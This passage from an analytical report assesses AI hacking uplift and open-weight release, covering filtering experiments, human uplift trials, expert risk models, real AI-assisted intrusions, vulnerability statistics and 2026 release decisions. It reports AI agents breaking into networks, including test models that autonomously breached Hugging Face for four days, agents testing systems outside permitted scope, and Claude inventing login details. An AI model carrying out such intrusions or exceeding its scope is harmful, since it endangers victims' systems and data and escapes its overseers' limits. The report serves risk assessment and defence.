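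Even this modest effect may be partly chance. The four scores Moonshot published for the test, 33.3%, 81.0%, 85.7% and 90.5%, match solving 7, 17, 18 and 19 of 21 tasks. If the test had only 21 tasks, the entire measured effect of the filtering was a difference of two tasks. Moonshot could have settled this by publishing the number of tasks and the results of repeated runs.

In AISI's later test, the released version matched Mythos 5 on simulated networks, so filtering did not keep it below the closed frontier of June. This makes the filter look even weaker than it did in Moonshot's comparison, though the two tests measured different things. Faisal points out that AISI did not test exploit development, the skill in Moonshot's comparison, and Doing Life and its harder version both contain deliberately placed routes to the goal. Removing the data may have harmed exploit development more than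 the ability to find a way through a network. AISI also had no unfiltered version to compare, so its test can't show how K3.1 Pro would have performed with the missing data.

Hacking ability is probably hard to remove by filtering training data, because much of it seems to come from ordinary programming and long computer tasks, and a developer who removed all of that material would have no useful product. Filtering works better when the danger lies in particular facts that a model seldom needs for anything else, which may be truer of some areas of biology than of hacking.

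The best-known experiment on whether the effects of filtering training data last is about biology. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed material related to biological threats from a dataset, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on it from scratch, and then tried to teach them the missing material with further training. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text, more than ten times as much as models protected by earlier methods applied after pre-training. The researchers detected no loss of unrelated abilities from the filtering.

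That result is encouraging for filtering in general, but it applies only partly to hacking. The filtered models could still use the missing information when it was included in their input. A hacking agent reads documentation and source code as it works, so it often doesn't need to have memorised the facts. Its skill lies more in planning, testing and correcting mistakes, which a filter for dangerous facts would not remove.

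Later training can also add a lot of cyber skill quickly, as it did for GLM-5.3. Few attackers have Z.ai's resources, but Wei and colleagues improved a smaller model's results on easy hacking puzzles within eight hours on one chip. Nobody has published an equivalent test on K3.1 Pro, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and would take even more memory to retrain than to run. A state or a well-funded company could retrain it, but a lone criminal probably couldn't.

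But filtering protects people for long only if it withstands the most capable person willing to publish a retrained copy, because average attackers can download that copy. They could also switch to an unfiltered model of similar strength. DeepSeek V4.1-Flash scored slightly higher than the filtered K3.1 Pro on Moonshot's test, so one developer's filtering delayed attackers little once another open-weight developer had reached the same level.

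Filtering also takes the skill away from defenders, and a trusted-access programme cannot restore it as easily as it can with a closed model. A developer could train two versions, publish the filtered one and offer the full one to approved defenders through a service. Moonshot's comparison shows it had both versions of K3.1 Pro. AISI thinks several imperfect measures, especially in combination, could meaningfully reduce the risk of open-weight release, though none guarantees safety. No published result yet shows a combination that held for cyber skill.

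## Human trials, expert estimates and official assessments of uplift

Tests of a model working alone don't measure how much it adds to what a person could already do. An expert might gain little from it, and a beginner might be unable to use it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) defines uplift as a change in human capability or performance caused by having AI. Measuring it requires comparing people who have AI with similar people who don't. AISI did not design its Zero Energy test for this, and Zorz notes that AISI did not measure how much the Astra models could help a human attacker.

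### Trials with and without AI

AISI commissioned a randomised trial from RAND, an American research institute. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, in which 157 people attempted three simulated attacks between September 2025 and January 2026. The tasks covered network operations, operating systems, and finding and exploiting flaws. Half the participants could use chatbots, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

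Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest one, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical backgrounds. The effects on completion were generally not statistically significant, but a trial of this size can easily miss a real effect. For example, if 80 participants were novices, and 38% of those with AI finished compared with 20% of those without, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −1 to 37 points.

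AI helped novices most with the first questions in each attack. Aguirre and colleagues think it gave them some basic skills, or the motivation to continue. Novices who finished a challenge were also 2.2 times faster with AI, but this result was not significant either, and AI may have changed which novices finished. Refusals slowed people down. Half of those with AI met at least one refusal, and 40% of those who did needed three or more follow-ups. An open-weight model with its refusal training removed would not have caused these delays.

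These results were soon out of date. In April 2026 RAND gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, with instructions that contained no meaningful cyber knowledge. People with chatbots had mostly failed to solve the harder challenges within eight hours.

RAND concluded that anyone able to install Claude Code could now do the same, but it did not test this on novices. The April test used newer models and also let them run commands themselves, and both changes contributed to the improvement. In one case, a model used progress that a different model had left on the target, which saved time and money.

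When an agent can do the whole task, a novice's uplift is close to the agent's full ability. The remaining limits on the novice are installing the agent, paying for it and choosing a target.

*Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested people with agents and found a much larger effect. It paired 40 people, mainly by experience of penetration testing. One person in each pair, chosen at random, could use Claude Code with DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, an open-weight model. Everyone had eight hours to test an identical network, and experts scored each finding from 1 point for minor information to 8 for full control of a machine or its main function. The researchers also ran the agent once with nobody directing it.

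| Measure | People without AI | People with AI | Agent alone, one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 26.75 | 65.95 | 76 |
| Median score | 13 | 56.5 | Not applicable |
| Mean number of findings | 5.6 | 15.3 | 22 |
| Got into the internal network | 3 of 20 | 13 of 20 | No |
| Tested systems outside the permitted scope | 2 of 20 | 15 of 20 | Yes |

The person with AI scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs. The success rates for getting into the internal network differed by 50 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 24 to 76, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

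The agent alone scored more than the average person with AI but never got past the network's outer section. Yu and colleagues infer that people and AI together can go further than either usually does alone. They may be right, since participants stepped in 1,131 times and told the model what to do next in almost half of those cases. But a single run is weak evidence of what the agent can do alone, because even an agent that gets inside on half its attempts could easily fail once.

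AI helped ordinary performers more than the best ones. The highest score was 158 without AI and 135 with it. The group without AI also made 11 serious findings that the group with AI missed.

People with AI made 505 attempts on systems outside the permitted scope, while people without it made eight, although four participants accounted for most of the attempts. Such attempts are a serious problem for a legitimate tester. An attacker has no permitted scope, but careless scanning could still alert a defender. Yu and colleagues did not score detection.

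The experiment is the most direct evidence so far that an open-weight model can make people better at breaking into networks. It is weaker evidence about complete beginners because it was designed to study penetration testers.

Hacking competitions have more participants but offer a poorer comparison. In NeuroGrid, a 72-hour contest, 120 teams with AI agents completed challenges at a significantly higher rate than 958 teams without them, according to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*. But teams chose which category to enter, and those able to set up an agent may have been more skilled to begin with. In the live contest described in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026), all 41 participants in the study worked with AI, so the results can show how people use it but not how much it helps them.

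The evidence conflicts on who gains most. RAND's trial hints that novices do, while Mitchell (2026), in *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies*, reports that experienced NeuroGrid teams gained a lot and less skilled teams did worse with AI. Open-weight release adds new attackers if beginners gain most, but mainly makes existing attackers more productive if experts do. Agents have improved since both sets of results, which may have changed who gains most, because a beginner now has to contribute less.

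AI also helps defenders. Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, studied 58 people and found that with AI help they raised fewer false alarms when looking for phishing and missed fewer attacks when looking for intrusions. A trial in which both attackers and defenders use AI would be more informative, but RAND expects tests with active defenders to be much more complex and expensive, and their results to depend on the defenders' skill.

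Few trials exist, partly because they are slow and costly. RAND published its results in May 2026, nine months after the release of the newest models it tested. Open-weight models lag by four to seven months, so they had probably caught up with those models by then. Volunteers are also a poor substitute for some attackers. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) point out in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* that nobody can run a realistic trial with a state's best espionage teams.

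### Which stage of an attack AI makes cheaper

Even a large uplift on one task may not lead to more attacks if attackers are short of something else. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) describe Google DeepMind's way of checking this in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*. They divide an attack into seven stages, from scouting the target to stealing data or causing damage. For each stage, they consider the time, labour and knowledge required and how hard it is to repeat against many targets. They call a stage a bottleneck if attackers face serious difficulty there and defenders have a good chance of stopping them.

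The researchers drew on more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in attacks to put together a set of typical attacks to study. They then built tests for the bottleneck stages of these attacks, to see whether a model could help an attacker complete them with fewer resources.

AI saves the most time when it speeds up the bottleneck. In a hypothetical attack that takes 100 hours, scouting the target takes 10, developing an exploit takes 60, and extracting the data and making money from it takes 30. AI that cuts scouting time by 90% saves only nine hours, while the same cut in exploit development saves 54. A perfect exploit writer could then save only six more, because 30 of the remaining 46 hours are in the last stage. The hours saved understate the benefit to a beginner who can't write an exploit at all, because AI makes the attack possible for them.

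Rodriguez and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 Flash 50 new challenges, and it solved 12: eight of the ten easiest, four of the 28 medium ones and none of the 12 hard ones. They concluded that the model could neither carry out a full attack nor give much help with a high-impact one, and that AI was mainly helping attackers work faster and on a larger scale. The model could run only 30 commands per attempt, far fewer than in later tests, so its score may have understated its ability.

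They also warned that evaluators were neglecting skills such as avoiding detection and keeping access to a network. This warning has held up well, since evasion was still a weak point for GPT-6 Astra in Irregular's tests. On a monitored network, staying hidden may therefore now be the bottleneck. For many criminals, though, the main difficulty may come after the seven stages, when they have to launder the money and avoid arrest.

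### From expert estimates to expected damage

Murray and colleagues, several of them at SaferAI, go a step further and estimate damage in dollars. In each of their nine risk models, expected yearly damage is the product of four factors:

damage = attacker groups × attacks per group × chance of success × cost per successful attack

One model covers ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies by skilled criminal groups of about ten people. Its baseline, without useful AI, is 10 groups that each make 200 attacks a year. An attack succeeds only if every step in the table does, so the chance of success is the product of the nine probabilities. The last column gives the most likely values if the groups had unrestricted access to the best AI of late 2025.

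| Step | Chance without AI | Chance with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Getting in | 60% | 66% |
| Running malicious code | 50% | 61% |
| Gaining greater control of a machine | 70% | 76% |
| Exploring the network | 85% | 81% |
| Moving between machines | 65% | 70% |
| Collecting data | 90% | 90% |
| Directing the attack remotely | 90% | 93% |
| Getting the data out | 85% | 91% |
| Encrypting the victim's files | 80% | 82% |
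| All nine steps | 6.4% | 11% |

In the model, 30% of victims pay an average ransom of $550,000, which works out to $165,000 per successful attack. Recovery costs add another $650,000. Rounding the total to $0.8 million gives 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million, or about $102 million a year. As a check, Murray and colleagues calculated that each group would collect about $2.1 million in ransoms, or $210,000 per member before costs, which they considered plausible.

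With AI, the most likely number of groups rises to 12 and the number of attacks per group to 215. If the damage from each successful attack stays the same, yearly damage comes to about $227 million, 2.2 times the figure without AI. Each step improves by less than a quarter, but the total more than doubles because the gains multiply.

That calculation uses only the most likely values, while the full model draws many combinations from the whole range of estimates. For the case with AI, 90% of its results fall between $9 million and $1.75 billion a year. The top of the range is about 200 times the bottom, so the model can't support a precise forecast. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

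Nine cybersecurity experts produced the estimates for the ransomware model in a Delphi study. They considered a series of benchmark tasks and estimated how each factor would change if AI could solve them. They gave a best guess, a plausible range and their confidence in it, then discussed their reasons and revised their answers. This took so much work that they covered only that one model. Claude, playing five invented experts, supplied the estimates for the other eight models and the with-AI figures cited above.

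Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The human experts therefore predicted a much larger increase in damage. No record of real attacks is detailed enough to show which estimates were closer. One human expert's figure for AI-assisted attackers was a third of the figure without AI, apparently because the expert overlooked the starting value.

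*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) defends using expert estimates by noting that American regulators use them to assess the risks of nuclear power plants. But cybercrime changes faster than power plants do, and attackers adapt to defences.

AI increased expected damage in seven of the nine models. The largest increase was for phishing by amateurs, but across the nine models AI did not consistently help less skilled attackers more. The models leave out new defences, which makes the damage look larger. They also assume that safeguards don't stop attackers, which is fairly realistic for people using open-weight models.

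### Official judgements

In December 2026, Martin reported the National Cyber Security Centre's judgement that the capabilities of the leading closed models of the time were "likely to become available in open weight models in 2027". British intelligence assessments use a standard scale in which "likely" means a probability of about 55% to 75%, "highly likely" 80% to 90% and "almost certain" at least 95%.

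AISI quoted this judgement alongside the lag it had measured, which supports the judgement. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November 2026, so a lag of four to seven months would bring an open-weight equivalent between March and June 2027. Even a 13-month lag would be consistent with the judgement. "Likely" therefore looks cautious, unless the latest jump in capability is unusually hard to reproduce or developers stop publishing their best weights.

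The NCSC had made broader forecasts in an earlier assessment of the period up to 2027. It judged that AI tools would "highly likely" give intrusion capability to a wider range of states and other groups. According to DIGIT, it also expected AI to "almost certainly" shorten the time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation, which was already down to days. The NCSC is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, so it can draw on secret reports that may make its judgements better informed but that outsiders can't check.

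In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint call to action warning that AI was accelerating "the speed, scale, and sophistication of cyber threats" (Uren, 2026, *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*). The warning describes a present trend and gives no probability.

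Uren reads the statement as an admission that governments can no longer keep these abilities from malicious users, and argues that they should focus on better security. Uren's evidence includes a test in which Kimi 2.5, an open-weight model, was competitive with slightly older closed models on structured security tasks but worse at finding and exploiting flaws. The test supports the claim that open-weight models were already useful to attackers, but it is weaker evidence that restricting the strongest models is pointless, since a few months' delay can still give defenders time to fix flaws.

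The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of published research by an international group of experts, left open whether attackers or defenders would benefit more from AI. Readers can check its sources, unlike an intelligence agency's, but it was published in February, too early to take account of Mythos Preview or anything later.

### Earlier forecasts and what happened

Forecasts of technical ability have mostly been too low. AISI cut its estimate of the doubling time for cyber time horizons by about 40% in three months, and Help Net Security reported that newer models then surpassed AISI's projections. Uren wrote in June 2026 that attackers could not simply ask an open-weight model to run a fully automated campaign. In July, Kimi K3 completed a simulated intrusion on its own, although the network had no active defenders.

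The NCSC's forecast of faster exploitation has held up so far. In Epoch AI's Firefox experiment, it took as little as 12 hours to turn published fixes into a working exploit, compared with the days the NCSC had described. The experiment shows what attackers could do, but their usual practice may differ.

The forecast that many more people would gain useful attack capability is harder to check. The University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals* describes a study, due for presentation in June 2026, that found criminals experimenting with AI but apparently getting no real benefit. The researchers were more worried about companies adopting poorly secured AI agents and AI-written code. Their evidence predates Kimi K3 and every later open-weight model, so it can't show whether criminals have benefited from those.

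## Reports of real attacks: what has been seen outside the laboratory

Since the summer of 2025, attackers have used AI models to steal data from companies and governments in many countries. Most of the well-documented cases involve Claude, because Anthropic investigates misuse of its own service and publishes what it finds. There is much less evidence about open-weight models.

### Extortion and espionage in 2025

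In August 2025, Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) described a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data and demand money for it. The Japan Times (2025) reported that the campaign hit at least 17 organisations, including health-care providers, emergency services and government bodies, and that the demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000. If 17 victims each received one demand in that range, the demands totalled between $1.3 million and $8.5 million. This estimate does not show how much the victims paid or what they spent on recovery.

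In November 2025, Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, which attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about thirty organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them.

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work in a state-sponsored group's hacking campaigns, while people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each. If human labour were the only limit, the same staff could run five to ten times as many campaigns. The real gain was probably smaller, because Claude sometimes invented login details or presented public information as secret, and people had to check its output. A state-sponsored group already has skilled people, so this case shows that AI can save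 them labour but provides little evidence of how much it helps beginners.

### Lone attackers and small groups in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The table lists its main intrusion cases.

| Who | Targets | Known results |
|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking spies, consistent with the state-linked group Midnight Blizzard | More than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and Europe | Mail from at least eight organisations; over 300,000 identity records from a North African authority |
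| Criminals with suspected ties to the ShinyHunters collective | Companies and, through them, their customers | Over a terabyte from one technology provider; data on about 200 customers of another company |
| Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | About 50 organisations | Student and citizen records; several unknown flaws in a major security product |
| Russian-speaking criminal | Booking and finance platforms, then about 30 AI companies | 26 gigabytes from one victim, for which the criminal sought $1.5 million to $2.5 million |
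| One French-speaking hacktivist | 42 organisations, mainly political | Internal access to at least 14; records of party donors and members |

The hacktivist is the best example of a person with few resources doing what used to take a team. Working alone, the hacktivist got into a third of the organisations on the target list, then built a website for looking up supporters of a political movement by name. Anthropic concluded that sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind an operation.

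Most of the methods were old, such as stolen passwords, phishing and attacks on unpatched devices. But the hacktivist broke into at least four websites through an undocumented flaw, and the group with the undergraduates searched for new flaws around the clock. In Anthropic's view, the main change was in the cost of labour. Some breaches took two or three hours, and single operators handled dozens of victims at once.

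These cases can't show how common such attacks are, because Anthropic chose the most notable ones and calls them atypical. They also can't show what the same people would have achieved without Claude. People still chose the targets and decided how to make money from the data, and in several of the most serious compromises a person directed every step. A July 2026 report by Microsoft's threat researchers on one of the Russian group's methods gives some outside support for Anthropic's account.

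The attackers in these cases used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and none used Fable or Mythos, its strongest. The hacktivist was active in the spring of 2026, and by June the open-weight GLM-5.2 had matched Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks. A similar attacker could probably do much the same today with a downloaded model, although GLM-5.2 was weaker at long intrusions.

Several attackers stole API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a paid model, and ran their attacks on Claude at the customer's expense. The hacktivist did this for a month. Attackers without money can therefore use closed models too, at least until the developer or the customer notices.

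In 2026 Google reported stopping hackers who had used an AI model to find and exploit a zero-day vulnerability and were planning to exploit it on a large scale, according to a Fortune item in beSpacific's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*. Google did not think the model was its own Gemini. Without knowing which model the hackers used, we can't treat the case as evidence for or against open-weight release.

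### The accident at Hugging Face

The most autonomous intrusion into a real company happened by accident in July 2026, when OpenAI models under test broke into Hugging Face's systems. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said the company strongly believed there was "no malicious intent", as quoted in The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

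The intrusion lasted about four days with nobody directing it, according to SANS, a security training organisation. The models took no user data, but Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure because it could not tell leftover test code from real malware. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that AI-assisted monitoring first detected the attack.

This case is useful evidence about capability because Hugging Face, unlike AISI's cyber ranges, had its own security team. However, it doesn't belong in a count of attackers' successes, and an unreleased model did part of the work. The case also shows how hard it is for a victim to identify the model involved. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 events but did not know which model was responsible until OpenAI came forward.

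### Attacks with open-weight models

The clearest case comes from Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research team. It investigated a Chinese-speaking hacker who tried to exploit more than 460 targets, partly with AI and partly by hand. Unit 42 knows the AI was mainly DeepSeek because the hacker's agent accidentally put the contents of its computer online, including session logs and settings.

In the May 2026 session that Unit 42 recovered, DeepSeek chose products to attack, searched for vulnerable systems and tried to break in, all without further instructions. Every attempt failed because the targets' settings made the attack impossible. Unit 42 considers this a narrow failure, since targets with weaker settings would have been exposed. The hacker caused the confirmed damage by hand, taking data from three organisations and running commands on 11 other systems.

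Unit 42 thinks the hacker probably settled on DeepSeek because it was the most permissive model. The hacker had also set up access to American models, and OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had blocked requests and led it to disable an account it linked to the campaign. However, the hacker used DeepSeek's hosted service, not a downloaded copy.

A more damaging attack hit Taiwan's government in July 2026. CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan* reports that suspected Chinese hackers used open-source AI models. Dream, an Israeli security company, recovered about 1,400 of the attackers' files. According to SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government*, the attackers' AI system cracked 85 employee accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records over about four days.

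The attack later reached seven energy companies and the nuclear safety agency, according to Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster*. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed the attack on 13 August without attributing it to a state. The role of open weights is less certain, because SecureWorld and Tenable use "open source" to describe the agent software, a scaffold that can also run closed models.

State-sponsored Chinese groups may use open-weight models routinely. According to a Bloomberg report summarised by the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, these groups had more than doubled their number of attacks with AI. Taiwanese researchers said the groups mostly used DeepSeek, which was less capable than other models but cheaper and less likely to refuse. Some groups had also used Claude Code and ChatGPT successfully. If the researchers are right, a capable attacker may accept a weaker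 model in return for fewer refusals. But state-sponsored groups have money and skilled staff, so their choice is only indirect evidence about attackers who have neither.

Jason Baker of the security company GuidePoint told Axios that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily GLM-5.2 could be made to help with attacks. He said many AI-generated exploits and malware samples seen in real attacks "just aren't that good right now", and that most criminals lacked the skill to expand their operations with AI as much as they wanted.

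### The selection problem

Developers of closed models can monitor how people use their services. Anthropic, for example, reported studying 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 67.3% had used AI to make malware or other attack tools, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). No similar dataset can exist for people who run GLM-5.3 on rented chips, because nobody can monitor a downloaded copy.

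Defenders can still notice such an attacker's intrusion on their own network, but they usually can't tell which model the attacker used, as Hugging Face discovered. Unit 42 could name DeepSeek only because the attacker's agent made a mistake. Travis Lanham, a founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios that such an attacker has "zero visibility to any provider or defender", which is too strong for defenders.

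A lack of public reports is weak evidence that attacks using downloaded models are rare if investigators can seldom identify the model. Suppose, using invented numbers, that they identify and publicly report it in one such attack out of 200. The chance of there being no reports is then 0.995^20, or about 90%, if there have been 20 attacks, and 37% if there have been 200. Finding no reports therefore favours 20 attacks over 200 by only about 2.5 to 1. If investigators could identify the model in one attack out of ten, 200 attacks would almost certainly have produced at least one report.

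The same bias affects comparisons between models. Claude appears in many reports partly because Anthropic looks for misuse and publishes what it finds, so the number of reports is a poor guide to which model attackers prefer. Attackers may also be using models whose developers publish no such findings.

Lambert, who writes about open models, pointed out that GLM-5.3's weights had been public for more than a month with little public evidence of new harm. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) revisits that argument a few weeks later. The selection problem weakens the argument if "harm" means attacks traced to GLM-5.3. It matters less for total harm, since a large wave of successful attacks should show up in general statistics even if nobody can identify the model.

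### Flaws found and flaws exploited

Those statistics show a very large rise in the number of known flaws and a smaller rise in the number that attackers exploit. The most useful figures come from Google and the security company VulnCheck. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reports Google's figures. VulnCheck's data appear in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026).

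| Measure | Source | Earlier figure | Later figure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws disclosed in a month | Google | January 2026 | 10,740 in August 2026 | More than doubled |
| High-risk flaws disclosed in a month | Google | 131 in January 2026 | 350 in August 2026 | +167% |
| Newly exploited flaws per month | Google | 10.5 in 2025 | 18 in January to August 2026 | +71% |
| Exploited zero-days per month | Google | 8 in 2025 | 11 in January to August 2026 | +38% |
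| Flaws disclosed in six months | VulnCheck | Second half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | +45% |
| Newly exploited flaws in six months | VulnCheck | About 450 in the second half of 2025 | 495 in the first half of 2026 | +10% |
| Median time from publication to known exploitation | VulnCheck | 120 days in 2025 | 80 days in the first half of 2026 | −33% |

Defenders account for much of the rise in disclosures. Microsoft's July 2026 update fixed a record 622 flaws, and the company credited AI with the surge in discoveries, according to The Next Web. These discoveries are not evidence of more attacks, although attackers can study the published fixes, as the Firefox experiment showed.

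Garrity checked whether attackers were exploiting the flaws that researchers had found with AI's help. Of 1,061 such flaws, attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for all flaws disclosed in that period. Anthropic had reported more than 23,000 findings from Project Glasswing, of which 126 had entered the public catalogue of flaws. Attackers had exploited one of those 126. Garrity concluded that AI-assisted discovery had been "overhyped relative to the evidence available today".

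This is good evidence that the defenders' discoveries had not led to a surge in attacks by the middle of 2026. It is much weaker evidence about how attackers use AI, because a criminal who uses a model to find a flaw does not report the flaw to the catalogue and credit the model. Garrity also cautions that exploitation often comes months or years after disclosure.

Google and VulnCheck report very different growth in exploited flaws. VulnCheck counts far more flaws, about 82 a month compared with Google's 18, and a third of its cases are in website management software, often small add-ons for WordPress. Their different baselines explain little of the gap. VulnCheck separately reported 884 exploited flaws in 2025, so its rise is still only 12% when the baseline is the whole of that year. Google's figures include July and August 2026, when exploitation may have increased.

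Woollacott calls the rise in exploited zero-days marginal, but if 2026 continues at 11 a month, the year's total will be 132. That is well above Google's counts of 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025 (Paganini, 2026, *Google GTIG*). Better detection could account for some of the increase, and these counts don't show how many attackers used AI.

Exploitation was also growing before the strongest models came out. Rapid7 (2026), a security company, found that confirmed exploitation of newly disclosed serious flaws rose from 71 cases to 146 in 2025. Mythos Preview came out in April 2026, so it can't have caused that rise, and whatever did may still be increasing exploitation.

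VulnCheck's other figures are less alarming than the shorter median time to exploitation. Attackers exploited about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, almost the same number as in earlier years. The share exploited on or before the day of publication fell from 29% to 23%. The speed-up therefore seems to have mostly affected flaws that had been public for more than a month.

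Defenders patch slowly enough for that to matter. Simulint's *Vulnerability Exploitation Is Now the #1 Way Attackers Get In* summarises Verizon's 2026 study of more than 22,000 breaches. Organisations took a median of 43 days to patch, and they had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on the US government's list of known exploited vulnerabilities, down from 38% a year earlier. The 43-day median is much shorter than the open-weight lag of four to seven months, but it covers only the time after someone has found the flaw and written a fix.

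Ransomware figures are harder to connect to AI. VulnCheck found that 56.4% of the flaws linked to ransomware in 2025 were first discovered because attackers were already exploiting them as zero-days. This share doesn't measure the number of victims, and one well-known flaw may produce more victims than ten obscure ones. Total losses are also hard to interpret, because they depend on which companies the criminals hit and how many pay. Lambert argues that cryptocurrency thefts are a poor sign of new harm because they were common long before capable AI models.

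### The disclosures of October 2026

Some security experts called October 2026 "Black October" because of a series of serious disclosures and incidents that month. The most important disclosure concerned two flaws in PHP, the programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites. The flaws were about a decade old, and Lake (2026), in *The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane*, reports that researchers found them with the help of AI models.

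On 21 October the US cybersecurity agency CISA said it had not yet seen anyone exploit the flaws. Five days later it added them to its list of flaws under active attack and gave civilian federal agencies until 29 October to fix their systems. Junfeng Yang, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Lake that AI was making old flaws cheaper to find and exploit while defence had not sped up. Yang thinks this advantage for attackers could be temporary if AI learns to apply patches automatically without interrupting a website.

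In the PHP case, defenders found two flaws that people had missed for ten years, but attackers then moved faster than website owners could patch. This is a real example of the patch gap. It does not show that the attackers used AI, let alone an open-weight model, because a skilled person can also write an exploit from a published fix within five days.

Other incidents that month had different causes, including human error and AI agents that exceeded their instructions, so the number of headlines is a poor measure of how much attackers gained. At the end of October, Lambert largely stood by the earlier argument but was now "nervous about it", and noted that emergency responders were reportedly under strain.

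### Do attackers need better models?

Many security professionals doubt that stronger models change much for ordinary crime. Sanabria (2026) argues in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* that criminals want easy money and already get it from flaws that are years old, so they have little reason to pay for a model to find new ones. Sanabria had seen evidence that attackers use AI for phishing, copying websites and parts of some intrusions, but not that they routinely use it to create zero-days.

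Verizon's figures partly support this view. Exploited flaws were the most common way in, but they accounted for only 31% of breaches. A model's ability to write exploits doesn't help attackers who get in another way, such as with a password they already have.

The usual reply is that AI also makes the old methods cheaper. Suppose an attack on a small firm takes 40 hours of work at $50 an hour and has a 5% chance of earning $20,000. It costs $2,000 and earns $1,000 on average, so it isn't worth attempting. If AI cuts the work to four hours and costs $50 to run, the attack costs $250 and becomes profitable, even though the attacker has found no new flaw. These numbers are invented, but Anthropic describes the same effect in its 2026 cases, where cheaper labour made marginal targets worth attacking.

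This is consistent with Sanabria's prediction that criminals would adopt AI quickly if it could do the entire job. The claim that zero-day use had not increased now looks weaker, because Google published its higher count two weeks later. However, the increase was modest and its cause is unknown.

The sceptics are probably right that most attacks up to the autumn of 2026 did not rely on new exploits. The lag between closed and open-weight models therefore matters less for ordinary crime than for attacks on well-defended networks. A criminal who mainly needs help with stolen passwords and old flaws doesn't have to wait for an open-weight equivalent of GPT-6.2 Astra, because the models already available for download may be good enough.

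## The record of release decisions and the dispute over open weights

In 2026 three AI companies and the US government each had to decide who could use a model with unusual hacking ability. Their decisions are a practical test of the arguments about open weights, though only a rough one, because nobody can observe what would have happened if they had decided differently.

### Four decisions

When Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing on 7 April, it wrote that AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave its model Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, but withheld it from the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update of 22 May, says the company withheld the model because no developer yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse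 of such a model. By then the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity.

On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations, some of them in power, water and health care (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It said the necessary safeguards had still not been developed. A week later it released Fable 5 to the public with new safeguards.

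Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explained that the company switched both models off for everyone because it could not reliably check nationality in real time. The order cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic believed that the government had learned of a narrow way round Fable's safeguards. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the method had revealed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find.

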